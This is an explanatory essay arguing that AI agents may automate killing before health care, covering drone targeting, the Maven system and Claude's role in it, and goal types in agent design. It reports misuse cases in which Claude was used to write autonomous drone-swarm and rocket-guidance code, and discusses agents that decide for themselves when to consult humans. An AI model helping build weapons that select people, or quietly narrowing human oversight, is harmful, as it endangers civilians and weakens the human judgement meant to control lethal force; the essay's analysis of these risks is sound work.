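# AI agents in war and in health care: why killing may be easier to automate than looking after people's health

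## What is the claim, and who has made it?

Armed forces and hospitals both use artificial intelligence (AI), and software now makes some decisions that soldiers and doctors used to make. Several AI researchers think the military job is easier to automate, because a machine that finds and strikes a target can be simpler than one that has to cope with everyday life, and can fail far more often and still be useful. The same reasoning applies to medicine. If it is right, software will be able to kill people on its own well before it can look after their health on its own.

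An officer might send a drone to destroy an enemy vehicle somewhere inside a marked area. The drone flies there, searches with its camera for the kind of vehicle it has to hit, and dives on one that matches. This takes perhaps an hour. Afterwards the vehicle has either been destroyed or it hasn't, and if it hasn't, the officer can send another drone.

In the health care case, a piece of software looks after a woman with diabetes and heart failure for five years. It reads her blood sugar, weight and blood pressure, adjusts her medicines, notices when she stops taking them, and decides when a bad night means she should go to hospital. Treating her diabetes can worsen her heart failure, because some drugs that lower blood sugar also make the body hold on to water, which a weak heart tolerates badly. Even after a good year, the same work continues the next year. If she gets worse, it may be hard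 to tell whether the cause was the software, her illnesses or flu.

### The terms

Both jobs call for an AI agent, meaning software that pursues a goal over several steps and chooses its own actions with little human direction. In an LLM-based agent, a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) makes those choices. The drone doesn't need a language model. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, reports that the vast majority of AI in weapons still follows explicit rules, though serious efforts to add learning systems are under way.

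Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. In the essay *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares this to a chess program. People write the program and press start, but nobody tells it which piece to take. The Israeli Harpy drone comes close to being such a weapon. Russell described it in *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. He said it can wander over a designated region for up to six hours and dive on whatever fits its targeting criterion, such as the radar signature of an air-defence system.

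It is not always clear which weapons count as autonomous. In the summer of 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Ukraine, and The New York Times reported it as a fully autonomous weapon. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who wants a ban on such weapons, was not sure the label fitted. He pointed out in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026) that people had decided the drone would target gas tanks, picked the petrol station and chosen to fire. That looks more like terminal guidance, in which onboard software steers a weapon over the last stretch to a target that a person has usually chosen. Governments can also define the term to suit themselves. Britain has reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that can accept "higher-level intent". In June 2023 Russell told a House of Lords committee that under this definition Britain was giving up only weapons that may never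 exist (UK Parliament, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

A decision-support system analyses data and makes recommendations but does not act on them. A person approves or rejects each one. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes to military AI in nine countries, treats automation as a matter of degree and separates it from lethality. A highly automated system can be harmless, and a deadly one can be closely supervised.

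Soldiers call the steps of an attack the kill chain: find, identify, track, decide, strike and assess the result. Software can take over some of these steps and leave the rest to people. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that armed forces are automating the process piecemeal, in how they find targets, process them and present them to commanders.

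Health management is the continuing care of a person through monitoring, diagnosis, treatment, adjustment and follow-up. It is an open-ended task, meaning that nobody can fully specify its goals, inputs and duration in advance. A narrow task has one fixed goal, few kinds of input and a clear end. The drone strike, as described so far, is an extremely narrow task.

### The argument and where it comes from

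Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. A lethal task has one goal, runs a short course and ends in a result that people can see.
2. Those who deploy weapons accept frequent failure.
3. Health management has several goals that can conflict, goes on for years, produces results that are slow and hard to read, and leaves little room for failure.
4. So AI agents will take over lethal tasks before they take over health management.

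The step from the first three lines to the last is bigger than it looks. The first three concern difficulty and tolerance of error, but people do not always automate the easiest thing first, because they also consider money, law and conscience. A doctor might add that the argument compares a single act with a whole practice. Health care also includes fairly narrow tasks, such as calculating one dose of insulin, and war certainly includes broad ones, such as running a military campaign.

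In 2015 Russell spoke in Geneva at a meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty that hosts the main talks on autonomous weapons. One of his tasks was to judge whether anyone could build them yet. Arms control campaigners said that was 20 to 30 years away, while his robotics colleagues said 18 months at most. Russell listed what such a weapon needs (a vehicle, a way to perceive its surroundings, the ability to make tactical decisions, something lethal to carry) and concluded that all the component technologies already existed. In a 2022 essay he adds that a weapon is in many senses easier to design than a self-driving car. The car cannot make any mistakes, but a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough by military standards, because anyone worried about failures can send three instead of one.

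The 80% seems to be a rule of thumb, and Russell used a different number the next year. He told the Lords committee that a self-driving car has to operate with "eight 9s" of reliability, or 99.999999%, while a weapon would typically have one 9, or 90%, "if that". The weapon also doesn't need the common sense to handle a policeman and a flock of sheep on the road at the same time. Russell had made the car half of the comparison earlier, when he described a professional taxi driver's reliability in nines to Carnegie Council (2020). He also said then that autonomous weapons "don't have to be very smart", but he was making a slightly different point, that such weapons would be dangerous because of their sheer numbers, not because they might outwit humanity.

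Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, takes a similar view of the engineering in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Regulating the Third Revolution in Warfare*. He notes that a Predator drone already flies itself much of the time, and says it would be "a small technical step" to replace the soldier who decides when to fire. He fears "stupid AI", meaning machines that get the power to kill before they are competent to use it.

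Russell and Walsh both campaign against these weapons, and their case for a ban is stronger if the weapons are easy to make. Cummings has a different stake, because she thinks bans are impractical and wants much tougher testing. She expects AI weapons to have much the same reliability problems as self-driving cars. Her evidence is a breakdown of self-driving car crashes in California in 2023. Half involved possible false detections, in which the car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there and the driver behind runs into it. Another third came from unexpected actions by other people. Designers hadn't foreseen either problem, and both emerged only on real roads.

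This is a good reason to doubt that a weapon escapes the car's troubles, since it would rely on the same kind of computer vision. It does less damage to Russell's argument, because he never said that weapons would make fewer mistakes. He said that their owners could live with more of them. (Cummings also argues that generative AI cannot reason well enough for weapons, but that part leans on tests of GPT-4, a model from 2023, and it has dated.)

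Nobody seems to have published an explicit comparison with health care. The comparison extends Russell's argument by replacing his car with a patient, so any flaw in the extension is not his. The two cases are fairly similar, because care, like driving, produces situations that no designer listed, and a single mistake can kill. Care is harder in that most chronic illnesses don't end, as a drive does, but easier in that a care agent usually has hours to think and can ask a doctor, while a car at a junction has about a second.

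In his closest remark about medicine, Russell told the Lords that weapons work involves "a lot less nuance" than civilian AI but still calls for much more care about possible harm, in some ways like the care that goes into a diagnostic algorithm for cancer, where a mistake can kill someone. This qualifies his one 9 without contradicting it, because a weapon can be useful to an army at 90% reliability even if its engineers ought to build it as carefully as a cancer test. Premise 2 therefore describes what armies will accept, not what anyone should accept.

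### What the doctors argued

Doctors have also joined the debate over autonomous weapons, with an argument that moves from medicine to weapons. The first step was Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2019), dated 13 March 2019, which came from what it called the global health community and shows 276 signatures. The signatories called for an international ban. Most of their reasons would have been familiar to Russell: the weapons would be cheap and easy to mass-produce, terrorists and despots could get hold of them, and a very few people could kill very many. They added that it is morally abhorrent to let an algorithm decide to take a life. They did not draw on their experience of AI in medicine.

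Twelve days later, in *Lethal autonomous weapons*, an editorial in the medical journal BMJ, Javorsky and colleagues (2019) applied what doctors had learned about automated decisions to weapons. They wrote that medical AI had shown the value of people who take account of ambiguity, anomalies, weak data and context. The American Medical Association had adopted the term "augmented" intelligence in 2018 to stress that software should add to a doctor's judgement. If doctors maintain that an algorithm cannot replace humans in treating patients, the editorial's argument runs, how can anyone justify replacing human judgement in decisions to kill?

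This argument is about what people may justify, and it does not include the claim that killing is easier to automate. If anything, it seems to conflict with premise 1. Javorsky and colleagues describe the decision to kill as at least as demanding as the decision to treat a patient, with the same ambiguity and missing context, while premise 1 describes killing as a simple task. Both descriptions can be accurate because they cover different parts of the kill chain. Steering a weapon into a vehicle is simple, but deciding whether to attack that vehicle and the people in it may not be.

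The medical side of the comparison has also changed since 2019. The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, still prefers "augmented" intelligence, but its *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) accepts that AI may work independently in "specific, well-defined tasks", always under human accountability. That somewhat weakens the editorial's question. An arms manufacturer could reply that homing in on an enemy radar is also a specific, well-defined task, and the doctors would then have to rely more on accountability, or on the wrongness of letting a machine kill, than on the limits of algorithms.

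### Easier to build, to deploy, or to do lawfully

The word "easier" has covered three separate claims: that lethal agents are easier to build, easier to deploy, and easier to operate lawfully. Premise 1 is relevant to building and premise 2 to deployment, but nothing in the argument is relevant to the law.

Russell's inventory of parts and Walsh's small step make a fair case about how easily autonomous weapons could be built. But Russell himself raised a large complication before the Lords, which is that an enemy may try to deceive the weapon, whereas patients only occasionally mislead their doctors. Someone who knows how a weapon recognises tanks can print a pattern on a tank that makes the software classify it as an ostrich, or one on a lamppost that makes the software classify it as a tank. Russell thought that even companies with long experience of testing AI would find it very hard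 to anticipate such tricks in war.

Deployment also depends on people's choices, and up to 2023 autonomous weapons arrived more slowly than the argument suggests. Russell told the committee that most people in AI were surprised by the slow pace, since the problem was "considerably easier" than designing self-driving cars. He attributed the delay partly to policymakers' fear of breaking the laws of war. He also thought that the most talented researchers would not work on such weapons, and that civilian firms paid far better. So the tolerance for failure that premise 2 attributes to armies was not enough to get the weapons into the field quickly.

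The legal claim is the weakest of the three. The rules of war require an attacker to tell soldiers from civilians and to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military gain. Russell thought engineers could test a system's ability to tell soldiers from civilians much as they already test other recognition software. But he considered it very difficult to design a system that could reliably weigh harm against gain, or even a laboratory test for one, because the judgment depends so much on the wider military situation. Walsh was blunter in UNSW's *AI weaponry should be banned from the battlefield* (2023): "We can't build machines that can make those sorts of subtle distinctions." He thinks that replacing the soldier is a small technical step, but that using the resulting machine breaks the law.

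One of the Lords asked Russell about a drone attack on a wedding in Afghanistan, for which nobody had been prosecuted. Russell answered that the commander in such a case had presumably made a mistake in good faith. But a commander who launches an autonomous weapon known to be unable to tell a wedding from a legitimate target, he said, is deliberately choosing to use an indiscriminate weapon.

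## Which jobs in war have been given to AI agents?

Most of the work that armed forces have given to software comes before a strike: searching images, sorting intelligence, ranking targets and matching them with weapons. Drones that search a marked area and dive on a vehicle do only a small part of what software does in war. A person usually approves the results of the pre-strike work. Few of the systems that do this work are AI agents in the strict sense, because most do one job and pass the result on, but the Pentagon now wants agents that join the jobs together.

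### The kill chain, step by step

Armies automated the search for targets early, because they had far more images than their analysts could review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes computer-vision models that do a narrow task. They scan satellite and drone video and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target, and analysts check the labels.

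Finding a particular person is much more open-ended, since the clues could be anywhere. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). In one test, models had to work out which of many invented social media accounts belonged to the same person. A typical case ran to about 37,000 words, which would take an analyst two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview finished its whole assessment in about 11 minutes. In another test, it guessed where people had taken their photographs, with a median error of 37 km. That might be accurate enough to tell an intelligence agency which city to search, but it is not accurate enough to aim a weapon.

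The next step is to identify what, or who, the software has found. This is a narrow task for ships, and some anti-ship missiles can already pick one vessel out of a group, but it is much harder for people. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military software, describes Israel's Lavender system, which gives each person in a database a risk score based on phone and messaging records, social media connections and frequent changes of address. The system flags the highest scorers for possible attack. Most public information about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Lavender treats identifying fighters as a narrow task with a fixed list of inputs, which it isn't, because people move house for many reasons, especially in a war.

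Tracking is more routine. Following one vehicle is a narrow task, unless the vehicle is surrounded by similar ones. Software can put drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one map, where analysts once had to compare printouts from terminals in different places. People still choose which targets to track.

People have kept the decision to strike, at least formally. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) gives an account of the American procedure by Shashank Joshi of The Economist. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a list of places, such as schools, that nobody may strike. A "weaponeer" matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer explains the consequences. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff use the plan to write orders for individual units. Software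 can speed up much of this, but Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target. Selecting targets is an open-ended task because a good choice depends on the law, the enemy's next move and the purpose of the war.

In a strike, software often has only the very narrow task of steering the weapon during its final approach to the target. On current Ukrainian drones that a pilot flies by video, it takes over for the last few hundred metres, where jamming can cut the video link. The German firm Helsing has tested software in air combat, a much broader task. The software flew a Gripen fighter against a piloted one, with a human on board to supervise.

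The last job is assessing the result of an attack. Software can help with the narrow task of judging from images whether a building is still standing. Finding out who was inside, and whether the building should have been on the target list, is a broader task, and armies seem less interested in automating it. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, said in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm in AI tools, "so they don't get them". *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm.

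### From sensor to strike: Maven

The Maven Smart System is the best-documented decision-support system that spans these steps. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data company, took over, and by May 2025 the ceiling on its Maven contract had passed $1 billion.

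In 2024, the version of Maven at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models label possible targets in images, and other software checks them against military databases and public material such as social media posts. When an operator clicks on a target, Maven lists the aircraft and other weapons within reach and ranks them by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The operator picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. A person therefore chooses both the target and the weapon, but largely from options that software has put together.

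Much of the time Maven saves used to go on clerical work. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the project's founding director, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war. Exercises are easier than war, but the difference in staff is about a hundredfold, so the saving could be much smaller in war and still be large.

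In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS puts that at ten times what was possible before the system existed. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, senior officials said that Maven identified the top-priority targets and helped to choose the weapons. The figure counts targets struck with Maven's help rather than targets Maven discovered, and many of them had probably been in databases since before the war. The pace later slowed. O'Connor gives a total of 13,000 targets after a month, or roughly 430 a day, and by July the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted.

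A thousand targets in a day is about one every 90 seconds. Many teams work in parallel, so any single target may have had much longer. Still, Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators get for review is "exceedingly small". CSIS, by contrast, says that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it relied partly on Palantir's own unpublished documentation. The war has also produced at least one serious counterexample, the strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day. Defense One concluded from that strike that the system moved faster than people could check its data.

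### What Claude did in Maven

Accounts of Claude's part in Maven differ. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet relaying a Washington Post report, says Maven "powered by" Claude suggested targets, gave their coordinates, ranked them by importance and evaluated strikes afterwards. Defense One calls Claude an add-on that helps an operator use the other parts of Maven but does not itself recommend targets.

These accounts may conflict less than they appear to. The Post was describing Maven and Claude together, and the parts of Maven that merge data and assess damage are older than any large language model. Most likely, other software found and ranked the targets while Claude let operators question the system in plain language. But a former Maven technology chief said that language models can also take in thousands of detections and look for patterns over time, which is close to suggesting targets. An anonymous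 official credited language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that he did not know what role Claude had played in the Minab strike. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), he also said the use had not violated the company's policies, because a human makes the final decision. Anthropic's Pentagon contract restricted mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, but did not rule out using Claude to help with targeting if a person gave the order.

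The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove those restrictions and permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk, which requires contractors to remove Claude from the products they use in Pentagon work. In April, Al-Monitor (2026) still named Claude as the model behind Maven's plain-language interface. By mid-June, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, had said under oath that Maven also used Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI.

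According to Stanley's statement, reported in Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, Maven had enabled US forces to hit 2,000 targets within 96 hours. The Justice Department used the statement to defend xAI's gas turbines against an environmental lawsuit, so the government had a motive to stress how much it needed Grok. Even so, the filing did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions on its own, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*.

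### What LLM-based agents would add

CSIS describes Maven as a system in which a person moves the work from one step to the next. An agent based on a large language model could do that too. Such an agent takes a goal in ordinary words, plans the steps, uses other software to carry them out, checks the results and repeats until it has met the goal.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for experiments with agents at every stage, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Within days, the department's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that lets commanders direct autonomous vehicles in plain language. Palantir already gives Maven users tools for building AI assistants, and in March 2026 it published an example in which an agent received detections from drone sensors and suggested next steps. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes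 $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion battle management platform.

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) explains why armies would want such agents. Suppose a commander says during an operation that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage. Older software can only look for what it was programmed or trained to find. An agent could search every camera feed for the colour of the hostage's clothes and report which truck is the most likely. An agent could also combine reports from different sensors, which is known as data fusion. If radar gave a vehicle's speed as 45 miles per hour and a camera gave 38, the agent could work out from the angles and delays that both had detected the same vehicle. It is unclear how far armies have got in using agents for data fusion. Davidovic's main example is Lattice, a battle management platform from the arms company Anduril,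 but she notes that there is no public evidence that it runs on an LLM-based agent.

She singles out four features that make the agents attractive:

- Initiative: an agent that is unsure about a target can point another sensor at it without asking anyone.
- Interpretation: it can read patrol reports and intercepted messages alongside sensor data, and notice when they disagree.
- Goal-directedness: it can turn an order to maintain air superiority over a sector into smaller tasks, and reorder them as things change.
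- Memory: it can raise the threat rating of a quiet sector because a similar radar pattern once came before an ambush.

The order about air superiority has no natural end, which makes it more like looking after the woman with diabetes than sending a drone to hit a vehicle.

Davidovic argues that each feature also takes a judgement away from a person. An agent that decides when it has enough evidence also decides when to consult a human. When it breaks the commander's goal into parts, it reinterprets what the commander meant. And because its memory affects how it interprets new data, it may respond differently to two situations that look identical to the operator. The operator can't tell whether the difference comes from extra information or a mistake.

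The draft text from the CCW talks calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Davidovic reads this as requiring, at the very least, that human judgement be part of the explanation for a strike. But much of that explanation lies in the data used to pick the target. She concludes that if an agent selected and interpreted that data, a person who then approves the strike is not exercising the judgement the rule was meant to protect.

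Amodei points out that a human still makes the final decision. Davidovic answers this objection with the case of a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left his alibi out of the file. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's omission explains the mistake. She also considers whether it is enough for people to exercise judgement when they design and test the agent, or when they supervise it. She replies that design is too remote to explain a particular strike. Supervision in real time would need another AI tool to interpret what the first one was doing, and she leaves open whether that could ever be good enough.

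This is a strong argument against relying on final approval, but it may also apply in part to decisions made without AI. Commanders have always worked from whatever their staff chose to show them, and the police officer in the example is human. The agent mainly replaces the judgement of the analysts, who could be asked why they kept one report and dropped another. How much that matters depends on whether investigators could rely on an agent's record of its own choices. Davidovic has grounds for doubt, since language models are opaque and partly random.

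She does not expect governments to ban these agents. She would rather governments stopped treating human approval as the central safeguard and put more work into testing and into limits that don't depend on a language model's interpretation.

### Planning, supply and paperwork

Much military work happens far from any target, and AI systems have been given some of it. Wood and colleagues describe PANDA, which the US Air Force uses to predict maintenance needs, and an Airbus system that has refuelled several autonomous aircraft in one operation. In 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched a programme that used AI systems to find flaws in commercial war games, hoping to discover strategies that commanders would overlook. A search tool called GAMECHANGER finds the relevant rules among Pentagon policies, which would take more than 100 times as long to read as *War and Peace*.

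Keeping aircraft flying through a war is a much broader task than searching a library of rules, because the enemy keeps changing the conditions. A system trained on past repairs may recommend full maintenance for aircraft that the commander expects to lose soon and wants kept just fit enough to fly. It may also learn too little about the worst failures, since a crash often destroys the data along with the aircraft.

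Wood and colleagues conclude from this variety that an objection to one kind of military AI may not apply to another. One complaint about Lavender is that it lets officers hand over the choice of who might live or die. That complaint has little force against terminal guidance, where a person has already chosen the target and the main worry is whether the weapon will hit the right thing. The worries about refuelling are mostly technical.

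Some objections to using AI for one military job do apply to others. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue that weapons and advisory systems should be under the same enhanced oversight if they rely on machine learning and contribute to decisions about lethal force, because both can fail in unfamiliar surroundings in ways that operators find hard to detect. That is reasonable, but objections and claims of success should still be tied to specific jobs. For example, the ability of software to home in on a vehicle it has locked onto is not evidence that software can work out who in a city is a fighter.

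### Writing the software

Coding agents, which write and test programs, can help to make a weapon without being part of it. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes the clearest public case. A small team in Russia, probably freelancers, used the coding agent Claude Code to develop software for a swarm of attack drones. They tested it in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. They designed the drones so that an onboard model could select targets, including people, and order a detonation with no human involved. The team claimed to have Russian state funding, but Anthropic could not verify this. It banned the accounts it had linked to the group, most of which had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

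The case involves two very different jobs. The small language model on the drone had only three options, which were to attack, observe or return to base, though choosing well among them may be hard. The coding agent had the more open-ended job of helping to build a whole system over months, with people directing it and tests to catch its mistakes. Armed forces may be using coding agents in the same way. CSIS thinks it possible that the US government uses them on Maven's software, though neither the government nor its contractors have said so.

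The agents' performance at this work depends heavily on the problem. In Anthropic's simulations, models wrote software to steer a drone into a vehicle, and could revise it after each attempt. The best performer, Claude Opus 5, hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80% of launches. Its hit rate across all nine settings, which included moving and camouflaged vehicles, was 20%.

Real tests are harder, but developers can learn from them. The September report describes a group in northern Yemen that used several copies of Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, with one writing the code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. The group test-fired the rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why.

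## What makes a task easy or hard to hand to a machine?

In Anthropic's simulations, steering a drone into a parked car was much easier than hitting one that was moving or camouflaged. So knowing that a task is lethal or medical isn't enough to tell how hard it is to automate. The table compares eight properties of the drone attack on an enemy vehicle and the care of the woman with diabetes and heart failure. The last property, error tolerance, is how often a system can fail and still seem worth using to the people who deploy it.

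| Property | The drone | The care agent | Who has it easier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of goal | Reach one result, then stop | Keep several things in range | Drone |
| Length | About an hour | Five years or more | Drone |
| Feedback | Usually within minutes: the vehicle is a wreck or it isn't | Minutes for blood sugar, years for organ damage, often ambiguous | Drone |
| What it can observe | One area, through a camera that smoke or camouflage can defeat | Regular readings and a medical history, but little of what she eats or forgets | Unclear |
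| Competing aims | One, if nobody else is near the target | Blood sugar, fluid, comfort and her own wishes | Drone |
| Cooperation | Needs none | Needs her to take the tablets and answer questions | Drone |
| Opponent | An enemy who hides, jams and sets out decoys | None | Care agent |
| Error tolerance | High for missed targets | Low for serious errors, higher for small ones it can correct | Drone, for misses |

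The drone has the easier job in most rows, but adding up the rows would be misleading because one bad property can make an otherwise easy task hard to automate. For example, a drone that flies perfectly can still fail if the enemy knows how to fool its camera.

### Goals that end and goals that don't

Designers of software agents distinguish two main types of goal. *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) illustrates them with a Mars rover. Carrying out a science experiment is an achievement goal, which the rover drops once it has finished. The rover also has a maintenance goal of always keeping enough charge to get back to base, so it has to watch its battery indefinitely and act when the charge runs low.

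Van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, write such goals in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. If φ is a condition, such as "the vehicle is a wreck" or "her blood sugar is in range", the main types look like this:

- Achievement, ◇φ: φ is true eventually, at one moment or more.
- Maintenance, □φ: φ is always true.
- Maintenance for a limited time, φ U ψ: φ stays true until ψ becomes true.
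- Reactive maintenance, □(¬φ → ◇φ): whenever φ is false, it eventually becomes true again.

The goal ◇φ ("φ is true at some point") is met if φ is true once, while □φ ("φ is always true") fails if φ is false once. The two are related by negation, since "always alive" means the same as "not eventually dead". If one group wants to kill a man within the year and another wants to keep him alive, the attackers need to succeed only once, while the protectors must succeed every day. This is probably the best formal reason to think that killing is easier. But it depends on the form of the goal, and soldiers who must stop every incoming missile are in the same position as the protectors.

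Most health care has a less strict goal than □φ. The woman's blood sugar will sometimes leave its range, and the agent's job is to bring it back, which is reactive maintenance. But the formula for reactive maintenance sets no deadline, so it would be satisfied even if her blood sugar took two months to return to range, and by then she might be in intensive care. A realistic specification would need time limits and a few strict rules, such as never letting her blood sugar fall so low that she passes out.

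Goals can also conflict. Harland and colleagues argue that an agent should suspend or abandon an achievement goal if it can predict that carrying on will break a maintenance goal. If several goals are harmless separately but would break the maintenance goal together, the agent can look for a smaller set that doesn't. The woman might want ibuprofen for a sore knee. Ibuprofen can make the body hold on to water, as some diabetes drugs do, so two reasonable treatments could together overload her heart. The rover's problem is simpler because its battery charge is one number and it can estimate how much each trip will use, whereas no gauge shows how much more her heart can take.

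The drone's goal also mixes achievement and maintenance, since it has to destroy the vehicle while staying inside the marked area and not harming bystanders. *Intention progression with temporally extended goals* deals with agents that have such mixed goals. The drone's full task is closer to ◇(vehicle destroyed) ∧ □(no bystander harmed), where ∧ means "and". But it has to avoid harming bystanders for only an hour, while the care agent's constraints last as long as the patient lives.

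### More ways to be dead than alive

A point from biology seems to support the claim that killing is easier. Explaining what makes living things complex, Richard Dawkins (1986) wrote in *The Blind Watchmaker* that however many ways there are of being alive, "there are vastly more ways of being dead, or rather not alive". He argued that if you threw cells together at random for a billion years, you would never get anything that could keep itself alive, even badly. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of cells make a working body.

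This is good evidence that random interference with a body is more likely to harm it than improve it. A care agent therefore needs a lot of information about the patient before it changes anything, whereas harming someone with an explosive requires no medical knowledge.

But Dawkins was counting arrangements of cells, and the count doesn't measure the effort of getting from one arrangement to another. The woman is already alive, so nobody has to assemble her from loose cells, and her body corrects most small disturbances without help. Dawkins makes this point a page later, where he describes staving off death as work. Bodies keep their temperature, acidity and water content different from those of their surroundings, and they die when that work stops. In diabetes, one of the mechanisms that do this work has failed. The agent has to stand in for that mechanism, which is a much smaller job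 than keeping a whole body going.

The argument also leaves out targeting, the part of an attack that needs AI. Explosives were lethal long before software could aim them. The software has to find the right vehicle, and there are vastly more ways to hit something else. In that respect, accurate targeting looks a bit like health care, since both require finding a rare right answer among many wrong ones. Unlike most medical errors, death can't be corrected afterwards, so an attacker's successes and mistakes are both permanent.

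### What the machine can see, and who is working against it

Good feedback lets a machine correct itself during a task and shows its designers during development which version works better. A drone closing on a vehicle can correct its course with every camera image, and a developer can score thousands of simulated flights by whether they hit. Blood sugar provides nearly as good feedback, because a sensor under the skin can report it every few minutes. But when a tablet prevents a heart attack, there is nothing to observe, and most patients who take it would not have had a heart attack anyway. Researchers can detect the benefit only by comparing large groups, which is why medicine relies on trials.

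The drone's feedback is also incomplete. A camera can show within minutes that a vehicle is burning, but not who was in it, and an army may find that out weeks later or never. If developers train and test their software on hits, it will become good at hitting targets but not necessarily at identifying who is in them.

The drone and the care agent lack different information. The drone sees the outside of a vehicle for a few minutes and has limited fuel. The care agent doesn't see the patient's meals or skipped doses, but it can ask her about them, order a blood test or wait until morning. It depends on her cooperation, since even a good plan fails if she refuses her tablets, but she can also help by telling it that the new ones make her dizzy.

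The drone's enemy tries to make it fail, for instance with the misleading patterns that Russell described to the Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023). He recommended very large and realistic simulations in which people try to put the system into difficult situations. Such tests would help, but an enemy can watch how a weapon behaves in the field and change tactics within weeks. Bacteria also adapt, but they evolve resistance to antibiotics rather than ways to fool the software that prescribes them.

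### Cummings's ladder

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, Cummings (2017) adapted a 1983 scheme by Rasmussen to sort tasks into four levels, with uncertainty increasing from the lowest to the highest.

The lowest level is skills, such as holding an aircraft steady, where the pilot makes constant small adjustments using constant feedback from the instruments. The next level is rules. When a fire warning lights up, the pilot steadies the aircraft and then looks up the procedure. Knowledge is needed when no rule quite fits. The captain of an airliner that lost both engines after leaving New York in 2009 had to picture what would happen if he tried to reach an airport. He chose to ditch in the Hudson River, and everyone survived. The highest level is expertise, which is fast judgement under heavy uncertainty. Cummings gives the release of a weapon as an example of a setting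 that demands it.

She thought that skills were the easiest to automate, if the sensors were good enough, and that following rules was also promising. She thought real knowledge and expertise were beyond computers for now.

The same job can be on different rungs in different surroundings. Navigation follows rules, and these cover much of what a drone has to do, because it flies through nearly empty air with a map of obstacles and no-fly zones. A driverless car also has to track every nearby vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian and guess where each will be in a few seconds. Cummings's framework supports Russell here, since the drone has simpler surroundings as well as more tolerant owners.

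Her examples of weapons support only part of his argument. She wrote that a drone could probably hit a fixed target on a military base, and that many countries already had missiles that could. But in 2017 she did not think a drone could tell from live images that it had found a particular person and that its weapon would kill nobody else. She thought identifying a specific truck carrying specific people was several orders of magnitude harder than telling a car from a bicycle. These attacks are all lethal, but they are spread over most of the ladder, with the drone that searches a marked area for a type of vehicle somewhere in the middle.

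Her view of the higher levels is now out of date. Models that work out which social media accounts belong to the same person are doing something very like knowledge-based reasoning, and so are coding agents that diagnose faults not listed in any manual. Her emphasis on uncertainty holds up better. However well a model reasons, it can't see through the roof of a truck, and more intelligence helps only if the model has a way to get the missing information.

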